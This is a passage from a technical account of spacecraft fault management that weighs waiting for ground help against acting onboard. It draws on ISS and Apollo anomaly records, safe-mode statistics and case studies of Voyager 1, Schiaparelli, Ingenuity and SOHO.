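Escalation helps only if the spacecraft survives until help arrives. Let λ be the hazard rate in safe mode, meaning the chance per hour of losing the spacecraft while it waits, and let *T* be the number of hours until help arrives. If λ is constant, the spacecraft survives the wait with probability exp(−λ*T*). The cost of waiting, as a chance of losing the spacecraft, is therefore

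1 − exp(−λ*T*)

Instead of waiting, the spacecraft can act on an onboard diagnosis. If the diagnosis is wrong with probability *q*, and acting on a wrong diagnosis loses the spacecraft with probability *h*, then acting has an expected loss of *q*·*h*. (Here *h* is a probability, not the time people need for a diagnosis.) The spacecraft should choose the option with the smaller expected loss.

Suppose that λ is 0.001 per hour, *q* is 25% and *h* is 20%, so that acting carries a 5% risk. If help is 13 hours away, waiting carries a 1.3% risk, and the spacecraft should wait. If help is 60 hours away, waiting carries a 5.8% risk, and the spacecraft should act. The two risks are equal at about 51 hours.

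The rule simplifies by assuming that a correct diagnosis always leads to a cure and that the spacecraft is safe once help arrives. It also assumes a constant hazard rate, which poorly describes a draining battery, since the battery poses little danger until it is almost empty. In that case, it's better to compare *T* with the time to criticality.

For most missions, *T* depends more on people and schedules than on signal travel time. In *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, Pujari, Imken and Lightsey (2019) modelled recovery time from records of 240 safe-mode entries by 21 spacecraft. They included signal travel time, the wait for the next scheduled contact, the investigation, the correction and other human delays. Their model predicted average recoveries of about 40 to 130 hours, depending on the mission and the cause, with a typical error of about 36 hours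 on events it hadn't been trained on. These times run until normal operations resume, so the first useful help should come sooner.

The example's hazard rate is probably too high for a sound safe mode. At 0.001 per hour, a spacecraft would have a 29% chance of being lost during the two weeks that JPL wants safe mode to last. At a tenth of that rate, waiting would be the better choice for up to three weeks, which helps explain why stopping is the default.

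Some faults develop too fast for a spacecraft to wait for help. Morgan gives the example of a valve on Cassini that fails to close after engineers repressurise the fuel tanks. The pressure could become catastrophic before the first warning reached Earth, so the spacecraft has to act on its own. For other faults, neither waiting nor acting alone works. NASA acknowledges that a system can't detect or isolate every catastrophic fault in time.

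The harm from acting on a wrong diagnosis also depends on the action. Firing an engine may be harmful, but restarting a unit is often harmless, so *h* is small and the software can try a restart without asking.

### When the estimates are wrong

Engineers derive λ and *q* from the same model of the spacecraft, and an unforeseen event puts that model in doubt. An error in either value can reverse the decision.

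| Time until help | λ per hour | Cost of waiting | Cost of acting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 hours | 0.001 | 1.3% | 5% | Wait |
| 13 hours | 0.01 | 12.2% | 5% | Act |
| 60 hours | 0.001 | 5.8% | 5% | Act |
| 60 hours | 0.001 | 5.8% | 10% | Wait |

When the risks are small, the rule amounts to comparing λ*T* with *q*·*h*. An event that tripled both λ and *q* would therefore barely change the decision, but there is no reason to expect the errors in λ and *q* to match.

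On Lunar Trailblazer, assuming that safe mode kept the panels facing the Sun would have made the estimate of λ far too low, and trusting the overvoltage alarm, which was false every time, would have done the same to *q*. More onboard autonomy would not have corrected these errors if it had relied on the same settings.

One approach is to stop whenever conditions are unfamiliar. People on the ground can consult design records and old data, and they can question the onboard software's model, which the software usually can't do itself. A single safe mode is also easier to test than hundreds of specific responses. Cassini's six recoveries support this approach, although its plutonium generators kept producing power whichever way it pointed. A solar-powered spacecraft depends much more on safe mode getting the attitude right, so stopping is risky if the model is wrong.

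Needless stops can also harm a mission. Pujari and colleagues' model predicted average gaps of about 150 to 600 days between safe-mode entries. With their recovery times, a mission would lose between 0.3% and 3.6% of its time. The loss can matter more than these percentages suggest, because some spacecraft with electric engines must thrust for weeks or months at a stretch, and a stop at the wrong moment can lengthen the journey and use up the margin. Pujari and colleagues also assume that one stop never leads to another, so their figures leave out cascades like Lunar Trailblazer's.

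Fesq and colleagues are trying to avoid unnecessary stops. Their software uses model-based diagnosis to identify failed parts of an attitude-control system, then checks whether enough working parts remain to keep control. If so, the spacecraft carries on with reduced performance, even after several faults. So far they have tested this only in simulation, and the diagnoses depend on the accuracy of the hardware models.

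Cassini's engineers shortened recovery from safe mode while keeping the diagnosis on the ground. In orbit around Saturn, the spacecraft had to correct its course three times per orbit, so a two-week recovery could have left it off its planned route. The engineers added a response that switched to the high-gain antenna one hour after safe mode began, which raised the data rate from 5 to 1,896 bits per second. A million bits of diagnostic data then took about nine minutes to send instead of more than two days.

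## What the anomaly records of crewed spaceflight show

An uncrewed spacecraft in safe mode can often wait for days while people look for the fault. A crew needs air and cooling constantly, so crewed missions have relied on mission control to solve urgent problems as they happen. NASA researchers have searched the records of Apollo and the International Space Station to find how often crews needed this help.

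Wu, Parisi and colleagues, in *Toward Enabling Safe Earth-Independent Mission Operations*, counted 362 anomalies on Apollo's 11 crewed missions, including 35 significant incidents that needed urgent diagnosis by an expert. They counted 33 such incidents on the International Space Station between 2002 and 2019.

### How the researchers counted

The researchers counted an event as an anomaly if NASA's own investigators had called it one at the time, however harmless it was. An engineering expert then marked it as significant if it met any of three conditions:

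- It affected a critical subsystem, such as power or life support.
- It used up an essential resource, such as the cabin's air.
- It involved uncertainty, meaning that it had no set procedure, needed a fault tree to find the cause, and could do harm quickly.

Wu and colleagues define an unanticipated anomaly as one with no established response, so an urgent incident was not always unanticipated. A power failure with a well-rehearsed procedure, for example, could meet the first condition. The counts of 35 and 33 probably overstate the number of unanticipated anomalies, though nobody has published the actual number. A prepared response can also be wrong if the anomaly has a different cause from the one expected.

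The station figures differ between papers and even within one. The introduction to Wu and colleagues' paper gives 67 high-priority anomalies needing urgent diagnosis between 2000 and 2018, but the paper later gives 33. *From Space to Street* (Vera, 2025) lists 68 high-priority "items for investigation", of which 33 were vehicle incidents requiring urgent diagnosis. The 67 is most likely an earlier count of all the high-priority items, mistakenly described as a count of those needing urgent diagnosis.

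| Record | Count | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo, all anomalies | 362 | 33 per mission |
| Apollo, urgent diagnosis needed | 35 | 3 per mission |
| Station, high-priority items | 67 or 68 | about 3.6 a year |
| Station, urgent diagnosis needed | 33 | 1.7 a year |
| Station, alarms calling for immediate action | 660 | 29 a year |

The average of 1.7 a year implies a period of about 19 years, which fits a count starting with the first crew's arrival in November 2000 better than one starting in 2002. Buckland, Parisi and colleagues add in *NASA's Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture* that the station had three to four urgent incidents a year during its "burn-in", the early period when weak parts fail and operators are still learning how the vehicle behaves. Ten of the 11 Apollo crews had at least one significant anomaly in which they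 relied heavily on experts on the ground.

### From the station's rate to a Mars mission

A crewed Mars mission would last about three years. At 1.7 urgent incidents a year, the crew should expect 5.1. If incidents occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of having none is e^(−5.1), or 0.6%, and the chance of at least three is 88%. At the burn-in rate, the expected number is 9 to 12.

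The station had 33 incidents in 19 years, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2 to 2.4 for its yearly rate. This chance variation matters little compared with the uncertainty about whether a new ship would resemble the station at all.

A Mars ship would be smaller than the station, with fewer parts to fail, which should lower the anomaly rate. But it would also be new, and more than 65% of the station's 67 high-priority anomalies came early, in 2000–2006. That is over six a year, compared with about two a year afterwards. Part of the decline presumably came from engineers sending up better parts and correcting procedures, and a crew in transit could receive only the corrected procedures. Testing the ship near Earth for a few years would reveal some of the early failures before departure.

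Apollo's record is a reason for caution in applying the station's rate to a Mars mission. No Apollo flight lasted two weeks, so the program's 35 urgent incidents happened within 22 weeks of flight at most, a rate of more than 80 a year and nearly 50 times the station's. Apollo crews flew new vehicles and spent much of their time on launches, engine burns and landings, when small faults become urgent. A Mars crew would coast for months but would also go through engine burns and landings.

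The crew is still very likely to face something urgent. Even at half the station's rate, the chance of at least one incident in three years is about 92%. The estimate of five incidents is much less certain.

NASA's Human System Risk Board tracks about 30 risks to astronauts. One is that a crew with less help from Earth will be unable to keep its vehicle working. According to Buckland and colleagues, the board rates this risk high (red) for Mars missions and for lunar missions longer than 30 days. *Determining Simulation Fidelity Necessary for Evaluating Onboard Vehicle Capabilities and Crew Roles* (Wu, Parisi and colleagues, 2024) puts the chance of an unanticipated major malfunction at more than 10% for a 30-day mission. This agrees reasonably well with the station's average rate, which gives a 13% chance of an urgent incident of any kind in 30 days. The board's view of the consequences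 relies more on judgement, because no crew has yet had to manage without quick help.

### How mission control resolves an urgent problem

More than 80 specialists support the station, with about 660 years of console experience between them, according to Vera. They cover 22 disciplines and include engineers in a separate Mission Evaluation Room. The crew normally doesn't see the telemetry these specialists monitor.

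When a controller notices an odd reading, she listens to her colleagues' audio channels, often more than a dozen at once, to find out whether other systems are behaving strangely. Engineers in a back room help her work out possible causes. In a major emergency, a flight director assembles "Team 4", an extra group that works on the problem in one room while the regular three shifts keep the station running.

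Wu and colleagues reconstructed five Apollo incidents and one on the station from transcripts and reports. They classified each activity as stabilising the vehicle, gathering data, narrowing down the cause or applying an established procedure. The teams rarely went through these in order, and often had to return to gathering data after a promising explanation or fix failed.

Two of the Apollo cases show how a large team helps. Lightning struck Apollo 12 twice within a minute of launch, and the telemetry turned into what looked like random numbers. One controller had happened to see the same pattern in an earlier test. Within minutes he had the crew switch the signal-conditioning equipment to its second power source, which restored the readings. On Apollo 14, a false abort command appeared in the lander's computer about four hours before the descent. Programmers at the Massachusetts Institute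 of Technology wrote a workaround, and the simulated lander crashed several times before they got it right.

A crew of four is much less likely to include someone who remembers an obscure test. The crew could perhaps carry a simulator, but somebody would have to write and test the fix while the others looked after the ship. The researchers chose these six cases, and all of them ended well, so the cases illustrate how mission control works but not how reliably.

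### A station failure replayed on the way to Mars

In *Extreme Problem Solving II*, Parisi, McTigue and colleagues (2022) worked out how an incident on the International Space Station would have unfolded on a ship bound for Mars. On 11 December 2013, one of the station's two external cooling loops became too cold, and software shut down its pump. About half of the station's equipment was at risk of overheating, and more than 30 alarms sounded in the first half hour.

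Neither waiting nor acting was clearly safe. Equipment could overheat without the pump, but running it could let very cold fluid freeze a heat exchanger and release toxic ammonia into the cabin.

Controllers told the crew to continue their normal work. They began restarting the pump within minutes, while deciding which equipment to switch off and which to move to the other loop. Half an hour after the shutdown, they realised the loop was still too cold, although they had commanded a valve to bypass the cooling entirely. Engineers looked up the valve's history and the manufacturer's data, which existed only on the ground. After days of failed workarounds, astronauts replaced the whole pump module on a spacewalk.

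With a one-way delay of 20 minutes, the earliest reply to the first alarm would reach the crew after 40 minutes. When the real controllers noticed that the loop was still cold, controllers working with this delay would have had only ten minutes of data. They also wouldn't send commands to a ship whose current state they couldn't see. Parisi and colleagues therefore moved the urgent tasks to the crew.

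| Task | Station, 2013 | Ship bound for Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Work out what has failed | Controllers interpret the alarms and telemetry | Four people interpret them, with onboard software |
| Restart the pump | Controllers send the commands | Crew starts the procedure before any advice arrives |
| Prevent overheating | Another team switches off or moves equipment | Crew does this during the restart |
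| Find the jammed valve | Controllers test it and engineers check its records | Crew tests it and needs the records aboard |
| Replace the pump module | Spacewalk with constant spoken guidance | Spacewalk without it |

In the paper's version, the crew gets through the first two hours, an assumption described there as optimistic. This was a desk exercise, so it identifies the tasks that can't wait for Earth but doesn't show whether four people could do them all. The last step also requires a spare pump module, and a Mars crew couldn't order another one afterwards.

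In a second case, expertise mattered more than speed. In July 2010, the station's oxygen generator shut down after a high-voltage failure in its cell stack, and the crew had to rely on the Russian generator. They had the right spare part, but when they tried to flush the water loop before installing it, the generator shut down again, and repeated restarts failed. Analysts on the ground traced this second shutdown to unusual sensor values that had triggered a fault in a software calculation, and only then approved the riskier job of replacing the part.

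In their 2024 report, Wu and colleagues list what a Mars crew would have to notice for itself during such a repair, including moisture at a disconnected hose and a flush that runs too slowly. Someone without specialist knowledge might not recognise either as a warning. But everyone had time to think because the Russian generator served as a backup, and a Mars crew with a similar backup could have waited for Earth's answers to most of its questions.

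More recent work tries to give the crew some of that help on board. On 14 January 2015, an alarm on the station indicated an ammonia leak, and the crew shut themselves in the Russian segment. Controllers noticed that the other expected signs of a leak were missing and traced the alarm to a faulty data unit. *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher, 2026) adapts this event for a Mars ship. In the paper's prototype, an AI system questions the crew about what they saw and sends a robot to inspect the closed module. Separate software ranks the possible causes, and the crew must approve a reset of the suspect unit.

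The prototype completed the whole sequence in a demonstration with a real robot, but the spacecraft telemetry and ammonia reading were simulated. The developers present the demonstration as proof that the components work together. They have not yet measured whether the prototype improves diagnosis, and they designed it around a false alarm whose cause they already knew.

### Tests with delayed or absent support

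Daphne-AT, a similar assistant, monitors life-support data, suggests causes for an anomaly and retrieves procedures. Texas A&M Engineering reports that graduate students in a virtual-reality simulation resolved more anomalies, took less time and had a lower mental workload with Daphne-AT than without it. Each student faced five anomalies with the assistant and five without.

The team then tried the assistant in NASA's Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA), a mock spacecraft in Houston where crews live in isolation. Eight crews of four, including engineers and pilots, stayed for 45 days each. This time the assistant did not significantly change how quickly they resolved anomalies.

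Daniel Selva, who led the work, thinks training explains part of the difference, because the HERA crews had more practice with the assistant and with the limited set of anomalies. If so, the HERA result is weak evidence about unanticipated events, for which nobody can practise. The students' result may be more relevant, although the laboratory sample was only 12 novices, according to *Evaluation of Trust in a Virtual Assistant Utilized for Enhancing Crew Autonomy* (Josan, 2024).

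These tests compared working with the assistant to working without it, so they don't show how it compares with slow advice from Earth. The Austrian Space Forum's *AMADEE-24 Science Series* (2024) describes an experiment designed to answer that question on a simulated Mars mission. Crew members worked with no support, with an AI chatbot, with a support centre delayed by ten minutes, or with both.

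Short delays seem manageable for simple tasks. In *Communication delay increases procedure time and instructor task load during simulated suturing*, Yeam, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned novices to learn stitching from a remote instructor with either almost no delay or a four-second delay. The delayed group was slower, though the gap had narrowed by the fifth stitch, and the quality of the stitches didn't differ. The instructors reported a higher workload with the delay. Four seconds is close to the time a radio signal takes to travel to the Moon and back, and the instructors already knew how to do the job. With an unfamiliar fault near Mars, the delay would be much longer and the experts on Earth wouldn't already know the solution.

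Evidence on harder problems is scarce. *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations*, a review of the research, found few studies that used Moon-like delays and few that examined problem-solving at the longest Mars delays. Researchers have delayed communications on the station itself, but managers there worried that complex tasks could endanger the crew, and the ground still received telemetry in real time. Wu and colleagues also surveyed the mock spacecraft and isolated stations that NASA-funded researchers use. Most reproduced isolation and confinement well, but few had realistic software or equipment that could fail in complicated ways.

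### How often uncrewed spacecraft enter safe mode

The best record for uncrewed spacecraft is the set of 240 safe-mode entries that Travis Imken of JPL and his colleagues compiled, starting with Galileo, which launched in 1989. Pujari and colleagues used it to model recovery times. A spacecraft enters safe mode automatically, so this count depends less on an expert's opinion of what was urgent.

Pujari and colleagues fitted a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for times between failures, to the gaps between entries. The probability of another entry within *t* days is

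1 − exp[−(*t*/228)^0.867]

This gives an 80% chance of another safe-mode entry within 400 days. The median gap between entries is about 150 days and the mean about 245, so a typical craft enters safe mode roughly one and a half times a year. That is close to the station's 1.7 urgent incidents a year, but probably by coincidence, since a harmless false alarm can also trigger safe mode.

The fitted exponent of 0.867 means that the risk of another entry is highest just after an entry and then declines, whereas an exponent of 1 would mean a constant risk. The chance of another entry within 30 days is about 16%, compared with 11.5% for a constant risk with the same average gap between entries. This could mean that operators sometimes return a craft to service before they have fully solved the problem, but combining troublesome and reliable spacecraft in one dataset would produce the same pattern.

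The curve also treats the gaps as independent. In April 2025, NASA's Juno probe entered safe mode about an hour before its 71st close pass of Jupiter and again 45 minutes after it, according to JPL's *NASA's Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode*. Under the fitted curve, the chance of a second entry within two hours is about 1 in 1,000, so the two probably had a common cause.

Recovery took longer than 72 hours in a little over a quarter of cases. In the best-fitting model, about 5% of recoveries formed a separate group at around nine days. *Initial Guess Generation for Low-Thrust Trajectory Design with Robustness to Missed-Thrust-Events* (2025) uses Imken's distributions to look for routes on which spacecraft with electric engines can tolerate such interruptions.

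### Events missing from the records

All of these counts leave out faults that nobody noticed. Dozens of specialists look for small changes in the station's data, and a crew of four would probably miss some of those changes. A Mars ship could therefore record fewer anomalies than the station even if it had just as many.

Mission control's help also affects which anomalies count as urgent. If a controller sees a pump slowing down and adjusts it that afternoon, the problem may never become serious enough to be counted among the 33. Without that help, more minor anomalies could become major, and Apollo had 327 that the expert didn't mark as significant.

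The crewed figures come from only two programmes, and the station is a single vehicle, so they can't show how much the rate varies between designs. The safe-mode database covers more spacecraft, but it leaves out any fault that destroyed a craft before it could enter safe mode.

Every Apollo and station crew in these records survived, with experts on the ground to help. The records are reasonable evidence of how often crews need such help, but they don't show how often crews would fail without it.

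## Spacecraft whose assumptions failed in flight

Anomaly records show how often something goes wrong, but they rarely explain how one wrong assumption led to a loss, or how people recovered from it. Case reports can explain this because investigators reconstruct a single event in detail. They can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because investigators write at length about dramatic failures and hardly at all about the flights on which the same assumption held. Two of the four spacecraft below never recovered, but we can't infer from this how often such failures end in a loss.

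### Voyager 1's failed memory

Voyager 1 has three onboard computers: the command computer stores command sequences and fault protection, another controls attitude, and the flight data computer packages science and engineering readings for transmission. Matsumoto (2016), in *Voyager Interstellar Mission*, described how limited the team's resources already were. Half of the flight data computer's memory had failed permanently during the years of the planetary flybys. The hardware testbed on the ground had broken down repeatedly and did not survive a move to new offices. Only the command computer had a simulator, so engineers made all but the simplest software changes on that computer. The staff had shrunk from about 50 people to the equivalent of 12.

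On 14 November 2023, Voyager 1's data became unreadable, although it still received commands and otherwise seemed to work normally, according to NASA (2024). The failed assumption was that the flight data computer's code would stay intact. The spacecraft's sensors were fine. But health readings also travel through that computer, so the fault cut off the information that might have revealed its source, as NASA explained in a statement quoted by IFLScience.

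Nothing aboard corrected the fault, and it took engineers more than three months to get a useful reply. On 1 March 2024 they sent a command they called a "poke", which prompted the computer to try different sequences in its software. Two days later, part of the incoming signal looked different from the rest. It wasn't in Voyager's usual format, and the team couldn't interpret it until an engineer at the Deep Space Network, NASA's system of large antennas, decoded it. By 10 March they knew it contained a readout of the computer's entire memory.

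NASA's March post described the poke as an attempt to get the computer to bypass a corrupted section, but its April post described it as a request for the readout. The March account fits better with the team's initial puzzlement. If it is right, the most useful evidence arrived partly by luck.

Engineers compared the readout with an older one from before the fault and found that about 3% of the memory was corrupted. A single chip had stopped working. They couldn't tell whether a particle from space had hit it or it had worn out after 46 years, but either way the remedy was to move the affected code elsewhere.

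No free area of memory was big enough to hold all of the code, so the engineers divided it into sections, put them in different places and adjusted them to work together. They also had to find and change every reference to the old locations in the rest of the software, since a program will fail if it jumps to an address that no longer holds its code. On 18 April they sent the part that packages engineering data, and two days later they received readable health data for the first time in five months. If the flight data computer still had no simulator, the first full test of the relocated code took place on the spacecraft, 24 billion kilometres away. Starting with the engineering data at least let the team see the state of the spacecraft before moving the science code.

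Voyager 1 began sending science data again after the team sent it commands on 17 May, the date given in NASA's *Voyager 1 Team Accomplishes Tricky Thruster Swap*. By mid-June, all four working instruments were sending usable data, according to Live Science's *NASA engineers finally fix Voyager 1 spacecraft*.

The distance explains only part of the delay. A round trip took 45 hours, so about 84 consecutive exchanges could have fit into the 158 days between the fault and the first health data. Nine days passed between the poke and the decoded readout, and the signals were travelling for less than two of them. People needed the rest of that time to interpret the data, and they had it because the spacecraft remained stable without their intervention.

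### A heater and a margin of less than a watt

Controllers occasionally turn on some of Voyager 1's heaters because warmth can reverse part of the radiation damage to its components, mission assurance manager Bruce Waggoner told CNN. When they sent such a command on 16 October 2024, they had calculated that the spacecraft would have ample power, but its fault protection detected an overdraw.

A spacecraft that draws too much power usually responds by turning off nonessential equipment. By 2024, Voyager 1's operators had already turned off everything nonessential except the science instruments, and its fault protection system saved power on the radio instead. According to NASA, the system first lowered the data rate, which changed the signal that antennas on Earth had to look for. It then seems to have triggered twice more, turning off the main transmitter (X-band) and switching to a second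 one (S-band), which needs less power but gives a much fainter signal. Voyager 1 had not used the S-band transmitter to contact Earth since 1981.

Engineers lost the signal on 18 October, guessed correctly that the data rate had changed, and found the signal again later that day. On 19 October it disappeared completely. The team suspected that the spacecraft had switched transmitters, and engineers at the Deep Space Network picked up the S-band signal, though nobody had been certain that it would be detectable from so far away. Both guesses depended on knowing what the fault protection could do. A controller free to invent its own response might have found a better way to save power, but engineers would have found it harder to work out where to listen.

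The Voyager 1 team didn't turn the main X-band transmitter back on immediately, because whatever had shut it down could have done so again. The spacecraft also had no usable backup amplifier for that transmitter, according to Matsumoto. On 22 October the team sent a command to confirm that the S-band transmitter was working. They returned to X-band on 7 November and were collecting science data again in the week of 18 November. The mission lost the readings in between, because Voyager 1 doesn't store them.

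Mission manager Kareem Badaruddin told CNN that the team now often works with a margin of less than a watt, and that at this level its model of available power must be uncertain or incomplete. The team had kept a small reserve for such errors but used it earlier in 2024 to keep the instruments running longer. Voyager 1 is losing power at a rate that would use up a one-watt margin in three months, even if the team knew the margin exactly.

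Another assumption about heat had turned out to be too pessimistic. Over the previous five years or so, the team had turned off heaters that kept the instruments at their intended temperatures. The instruments kept working at temperatures lower than any engineers had tested them at in the 1970s. Nobody could have counted on that beforehand, so their survival doesn't mean the next step outside the tested range is safe.

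### Thrusters given up in 2004

Roll thrusters keep Voyager 1's antenna pointing at Earth. If the antenna were half a degree off, its beam would miss Earth by about the distance between the Earth and the Sun, according to Michigan Public's *A broken thruster jeopardized Voyager 1, but engineers executed a remote fix*. In 2004, controllers noticed that the heater switches on the primary roll thrusters had turned off by themselves. They took this as a sign of a fault and changed to the backup thrusters.

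By 2025, residue was narrowing a fuel line to the backup thrusters. The spacecraft had no third set, so engineers reviewed the old records and questioned the assumption that the primary thrusters were unusable. They suspected that an electronic glitch had turned off the heaters. If so, engineers might be able to turn them back on.

If they were wrong, firing the thrusters could have caused an explosion. Waiting was risky too, because the only antenna powerful enough to send commands to the Voyagers was due to close for upgrades on 4 May 2025. Apart from brief periods in August and December, it would be out of service until February 2026. After the closure, the team would have had to wait about three months for the next contact, instead of the usual few days. The team devised a test that did not ignite the thruster at first, and on 20 March learned that it had worked.

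The spacecraft already carried the component it needed, which had been labeled "failed" for two decades, so the fix required no new hardware and little new software. Spacecraft software that diagnoses faults can also write off a usable component if it removes the component from its list of options and never checks it again. However, rechecking has its own dangers when the component is a thruster.

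### A power swap and two silences in 2026

In early September 2026, engineers turned off three devices that help keep Voyager 1 warm and turned on three that use less power. They nicknamed the operation the "Big Bang" because they had to make all the swaps together. JPL explains that only the complete change would both save power and distribute the heat properly. Badaruddin told reporters at the event Foust covered that the change was partly meant to keep the propellant from freezing.

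The team planned this adaptation and had made the same change about six weeks earlier on Voyager 2, which was identical to Voyager 1 at launch. Without the swap, they would have had to turn off another of Voyager 1's instruments as early as summer 2027.

The Deep Space Network failed to detect Voyager 1 during a scheduled contact on 18 October and again the next day. The signal returned on 20 October. Engineers found that a group of thrusters had gone offline and that fault protection had switched to the backups, but they didn't yet know why. Badaruddin said that they had never seen the spacecraft do this. The silence began about six weeks after the power swap, so a connection is worth investigating, though the timing alone isn't evidence of one.

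Only Voyager 1 itself could have ended this silence so soon, because a command sent at the moment of the first missed contact would have taken about 24 hours to arrive. The signal that engineers received on 20 October left the spacecraft at about the time of that missed contact, before any such command could have arrived.

The next fault came on 14 November, when an antenna near Canberra received Voyager 1's carrier signal, the radio wave that normally carries its data, with nothing encoded on it. NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026) announced the loss of data four days later. JPL reported that the engineers then used the carrier signal and trajectory calculations to confirm that Voyager 1 had reached a distance of one light-day from Earth.

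A carrier signal that arrives without data still helps engineers locate the fault. Jspace News' *Voyager 1 passed one light-day amid a data outage* (2026) points out that the signal can arrive only if the attitude computer is keeping the antenna aimed at Earth and the antenna and transmitter are working. That leaves the parts that prepare the data and put it on the signal, including the flight data computer that failed in 2023. Project manager Suzanne Dodd said the team had seen this kind of problem before and was confident that data would return.

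A familiar symptom can have a new cause. In 2022, Voyager 1 sent garbled attitude data because its attitude computer had started routing the data through the wrong onboard computer. NASA JPL reports that a command to use the correct computer solved the problem, but engineers didn't know why the routing had changed and suspected a faulty command from another computer. If another memory chip has failed this time, engineers will have less free space for relocated code than they had in 2024. They are also checking for a link with the October silence.

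On 27 November, NASA said that it was still diagnosing the problem (Tangermann, 2026, *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day*). A spokesperson told the *Boston Globe* in early December that diagnosis might take weeks or longer (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Holding Their Breath as Radio Outage May Have Ended Voyager 1's*). Earlier recoveries are only a rough guide to how long the repair might take. When a memory error occurred in Voyager 2's flight data computer in 2010, engineering data returned after about two weeks and science data two weeks later, but the team needed another four and a half months to correct the resulting timing error.

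Voyager 1's next serious problem may be with its thrusters. Joe Westlake, who heads the NASA division that operates the Voyagers, told Foust that he was less worried about power than about a disintegrating diaphragm in a fuel tank, which could block the thrusters.

### Schiaparelli calculates an altitude below ground

Voyager's engineers have had months to correct their assumptions, but on Schiaparelli, a test lander that the European Space Agency (ESA) sent to Mars, any correction had to be made in less than a minute and a half. The lander entered the atmosphere on 19 October 2016 for a descent of about six minutes. Radio signals took nearly ten minutes to reach Earth, so engineers could not intervene.

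ESA's inquiry, published in May 2017, reconstructed the failure from data the lander transmitted during its descent. When the parachute opened, the lander swung faster than the engineers' models had predicted. The unit that measured its rotation reached its maximum reading and set a saturation flag. The flag stayed set for about a second, although engineers had believed it would clear after about 15 milliseconds.

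During that time, the navigation software kept adding up rotation at the maximum rate, as if the lander were spinning steadily in one direction. In fact, it was swinging back and forth. By the time the flag cleared, the estimated attitude was wrong by about 165 degrees, so the software calculated that the lander was hanging almost upside down under its parachute.

The error did no harm until the radar came on. A radar measures the distance *R* along its beam, and the software converted this to an altitude by multiplying it by the cosine of the estimated angle θ from the vertical:

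altitude = *R* × cos θ

The cosine of an angle greater than 90 degrees is negative. With the lander about 3.7 km up and an angle of 165 degrees, this simplified formula gives an altitude of 3.7 × (−0.97), or about 3.6 km below the ground.

The software compared the radar data with the estimates from the motion sensor, and this check failed for more than five seconds. But the designers had reasoned that landing was impossible without the radar, so after a time limit the software accepted the radar data anyway. It didn't check whether the attitude estimate used to interpret the data was correct. The estimated altitude was then below the release height, which met the condition for dropping the parachute.

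Schiaparelli's braking thrusters fired for only about three seconds, instead of the planned 30 or so. Their shutdown depended on an estimate of the lander's remaining energy, calculated from its speed and height. At roughly 70 metres per second, the speed contributed about 2,450 joules per kilogram. In Martian gravity, the estimated height of minus 3.6 km contributed about minus 13,400. The total was far below the shutdown threshold, so the thrusters stopped as soon as their control logic allowed. The lander fell for another 34 seconds and hit the ground at about 150 metres per second.

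The inquiry recommended several plausibility checks. The simplest, that altitude can't be negative, would have caught this error at once, as would a check that altitude can't change by several kilometres in a second. But either check would only have shown that something was wrong with the calculation, which the software's existing comparison had already shown.

A check on attitude would have been more useful. A lander that has been hanging from a parachute for a minute can't be upside down, so the check would have shown that the attitude estimate was faulty, and could have done so about 25 seconds before the lander released its parachute. The software could then have assumed that the lander was hanging straight down and used the radar distance as the altitude. Once the swinging had died away, the lander stayed within about 3 degrees of the vertical, and ignoring a 3-degree tilt at 3.7 km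 changes the calculated altitude by only about 5 metres.

The earliest chance to limit the error was at the sensor. If the software had treated a saturated reading as missing, it would not have built up such a large error, but it would have needed another way to estimate the attitude for that second.

Preventing Schiaparelli's failure would have required both a better check and a prepared response to its result. Investigators can support this conclusion from the recorded data, but they can't establish that a lander with both would have touched down safely, because Schiaparelli never reached the later part of its planned descent, where another untested assumption might have failed.

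### Ingenuity over featureless sand

Ingenuity, a small NASA helicopter, landed on Mars with the Perseverance rover in 2021. NASA planned up to five test flights, but the helicopter flew 72 times in almost three years. JPL, which built Ingenuity, investigated its last flight with the drone manufacturer AeroVironment and published the findings in December 2024.

The Ingenuity helicopter used a camera to track pebbles and other features on the ground. Its software estimated the helicopter's speed over the ground from its height and the distance a feature moved between images. The designers had assumed fairly flat terrain with plenty of visible texture, which was a sound assumption for the five planned flights. In late 2022, engineers sent up software that used elevation maps to correct for hills. This relaxed the assumption of flat terrain, but the helicopter still needed visible texture, and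 bare sand has little.

On 6 January 2024, Ingenuity cut short flight 71 over sand ripples and made an emergency landing. Controllers planned flight 72, on 18 January, as a brief vertical hop to find out where the helicopter was. Ingenuity climbed to 12 metres, hovered, and began to descend after 19 seconds. About a second later, its navigation system could no longer find enough features to track.

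The helicopter then had to rely more heavily on its motion sensors, whose errors build up. If the software's estimate of tilt were wrong by one degree, for example, the software would mistake about 0.065 metres per second squared of Martian gravity for sideways acceleration. Over the remaining 12 seconds before touchdown, that alone would cause a speed error of nearly 0.8 metres per second.

Ingenuity most likely landed on the slope of a ripple with too much sideways speed, then pitched and rolled so suddenly that the load broke all four rotor blades. The investigators had no eyewitness or flight recorder and acknowledged that other sequences of events could fit the data.

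No onboard response could have made stopping safe, because a helicopter in flight has to land, and landing was the step that required a good speed estimate. The helicopter could refer a problem to people only between flights. Flight 71 had been a warning, and people had 12 days to consider it, but keeping the helicopter on the ground would also have ended its flying. A higher hover might have brought better features into view, but one flight isn't enough evidence to tell. The helicopter was designed for five flights and made 72, which hardly suggests that the original assumption was careless.

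### How controllers lost SOHO

In the three cases so far, people either helped or were too far away to help. The case of the Solar and Heliospheric Observatory (SOHO) shows that their help is not always safe. This joint ESA and NASA spacecraft observes the Sun from about 1.5 million km from Earth, and a signal takes five seconds to travel that far. Controllers lost contact with it on 25 June 1998, soon after it completed its planned two-year mission.

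A joint investigation board found nothing wrong with the spacecraft. The trouble started with a revised procedure for calibrating the gyroscopes, which measure rotation. The procedure left gyroscope A switched off to spare it from wear. But the emergency mode, SOHO's version of safe mode, needed gyroscope A, and the procedure omitted the command that would have let the software restart it. The procedure also left gyroscope B, which fault protection used to detect an excessive roll, on a setting that multiplied its readings by 20.

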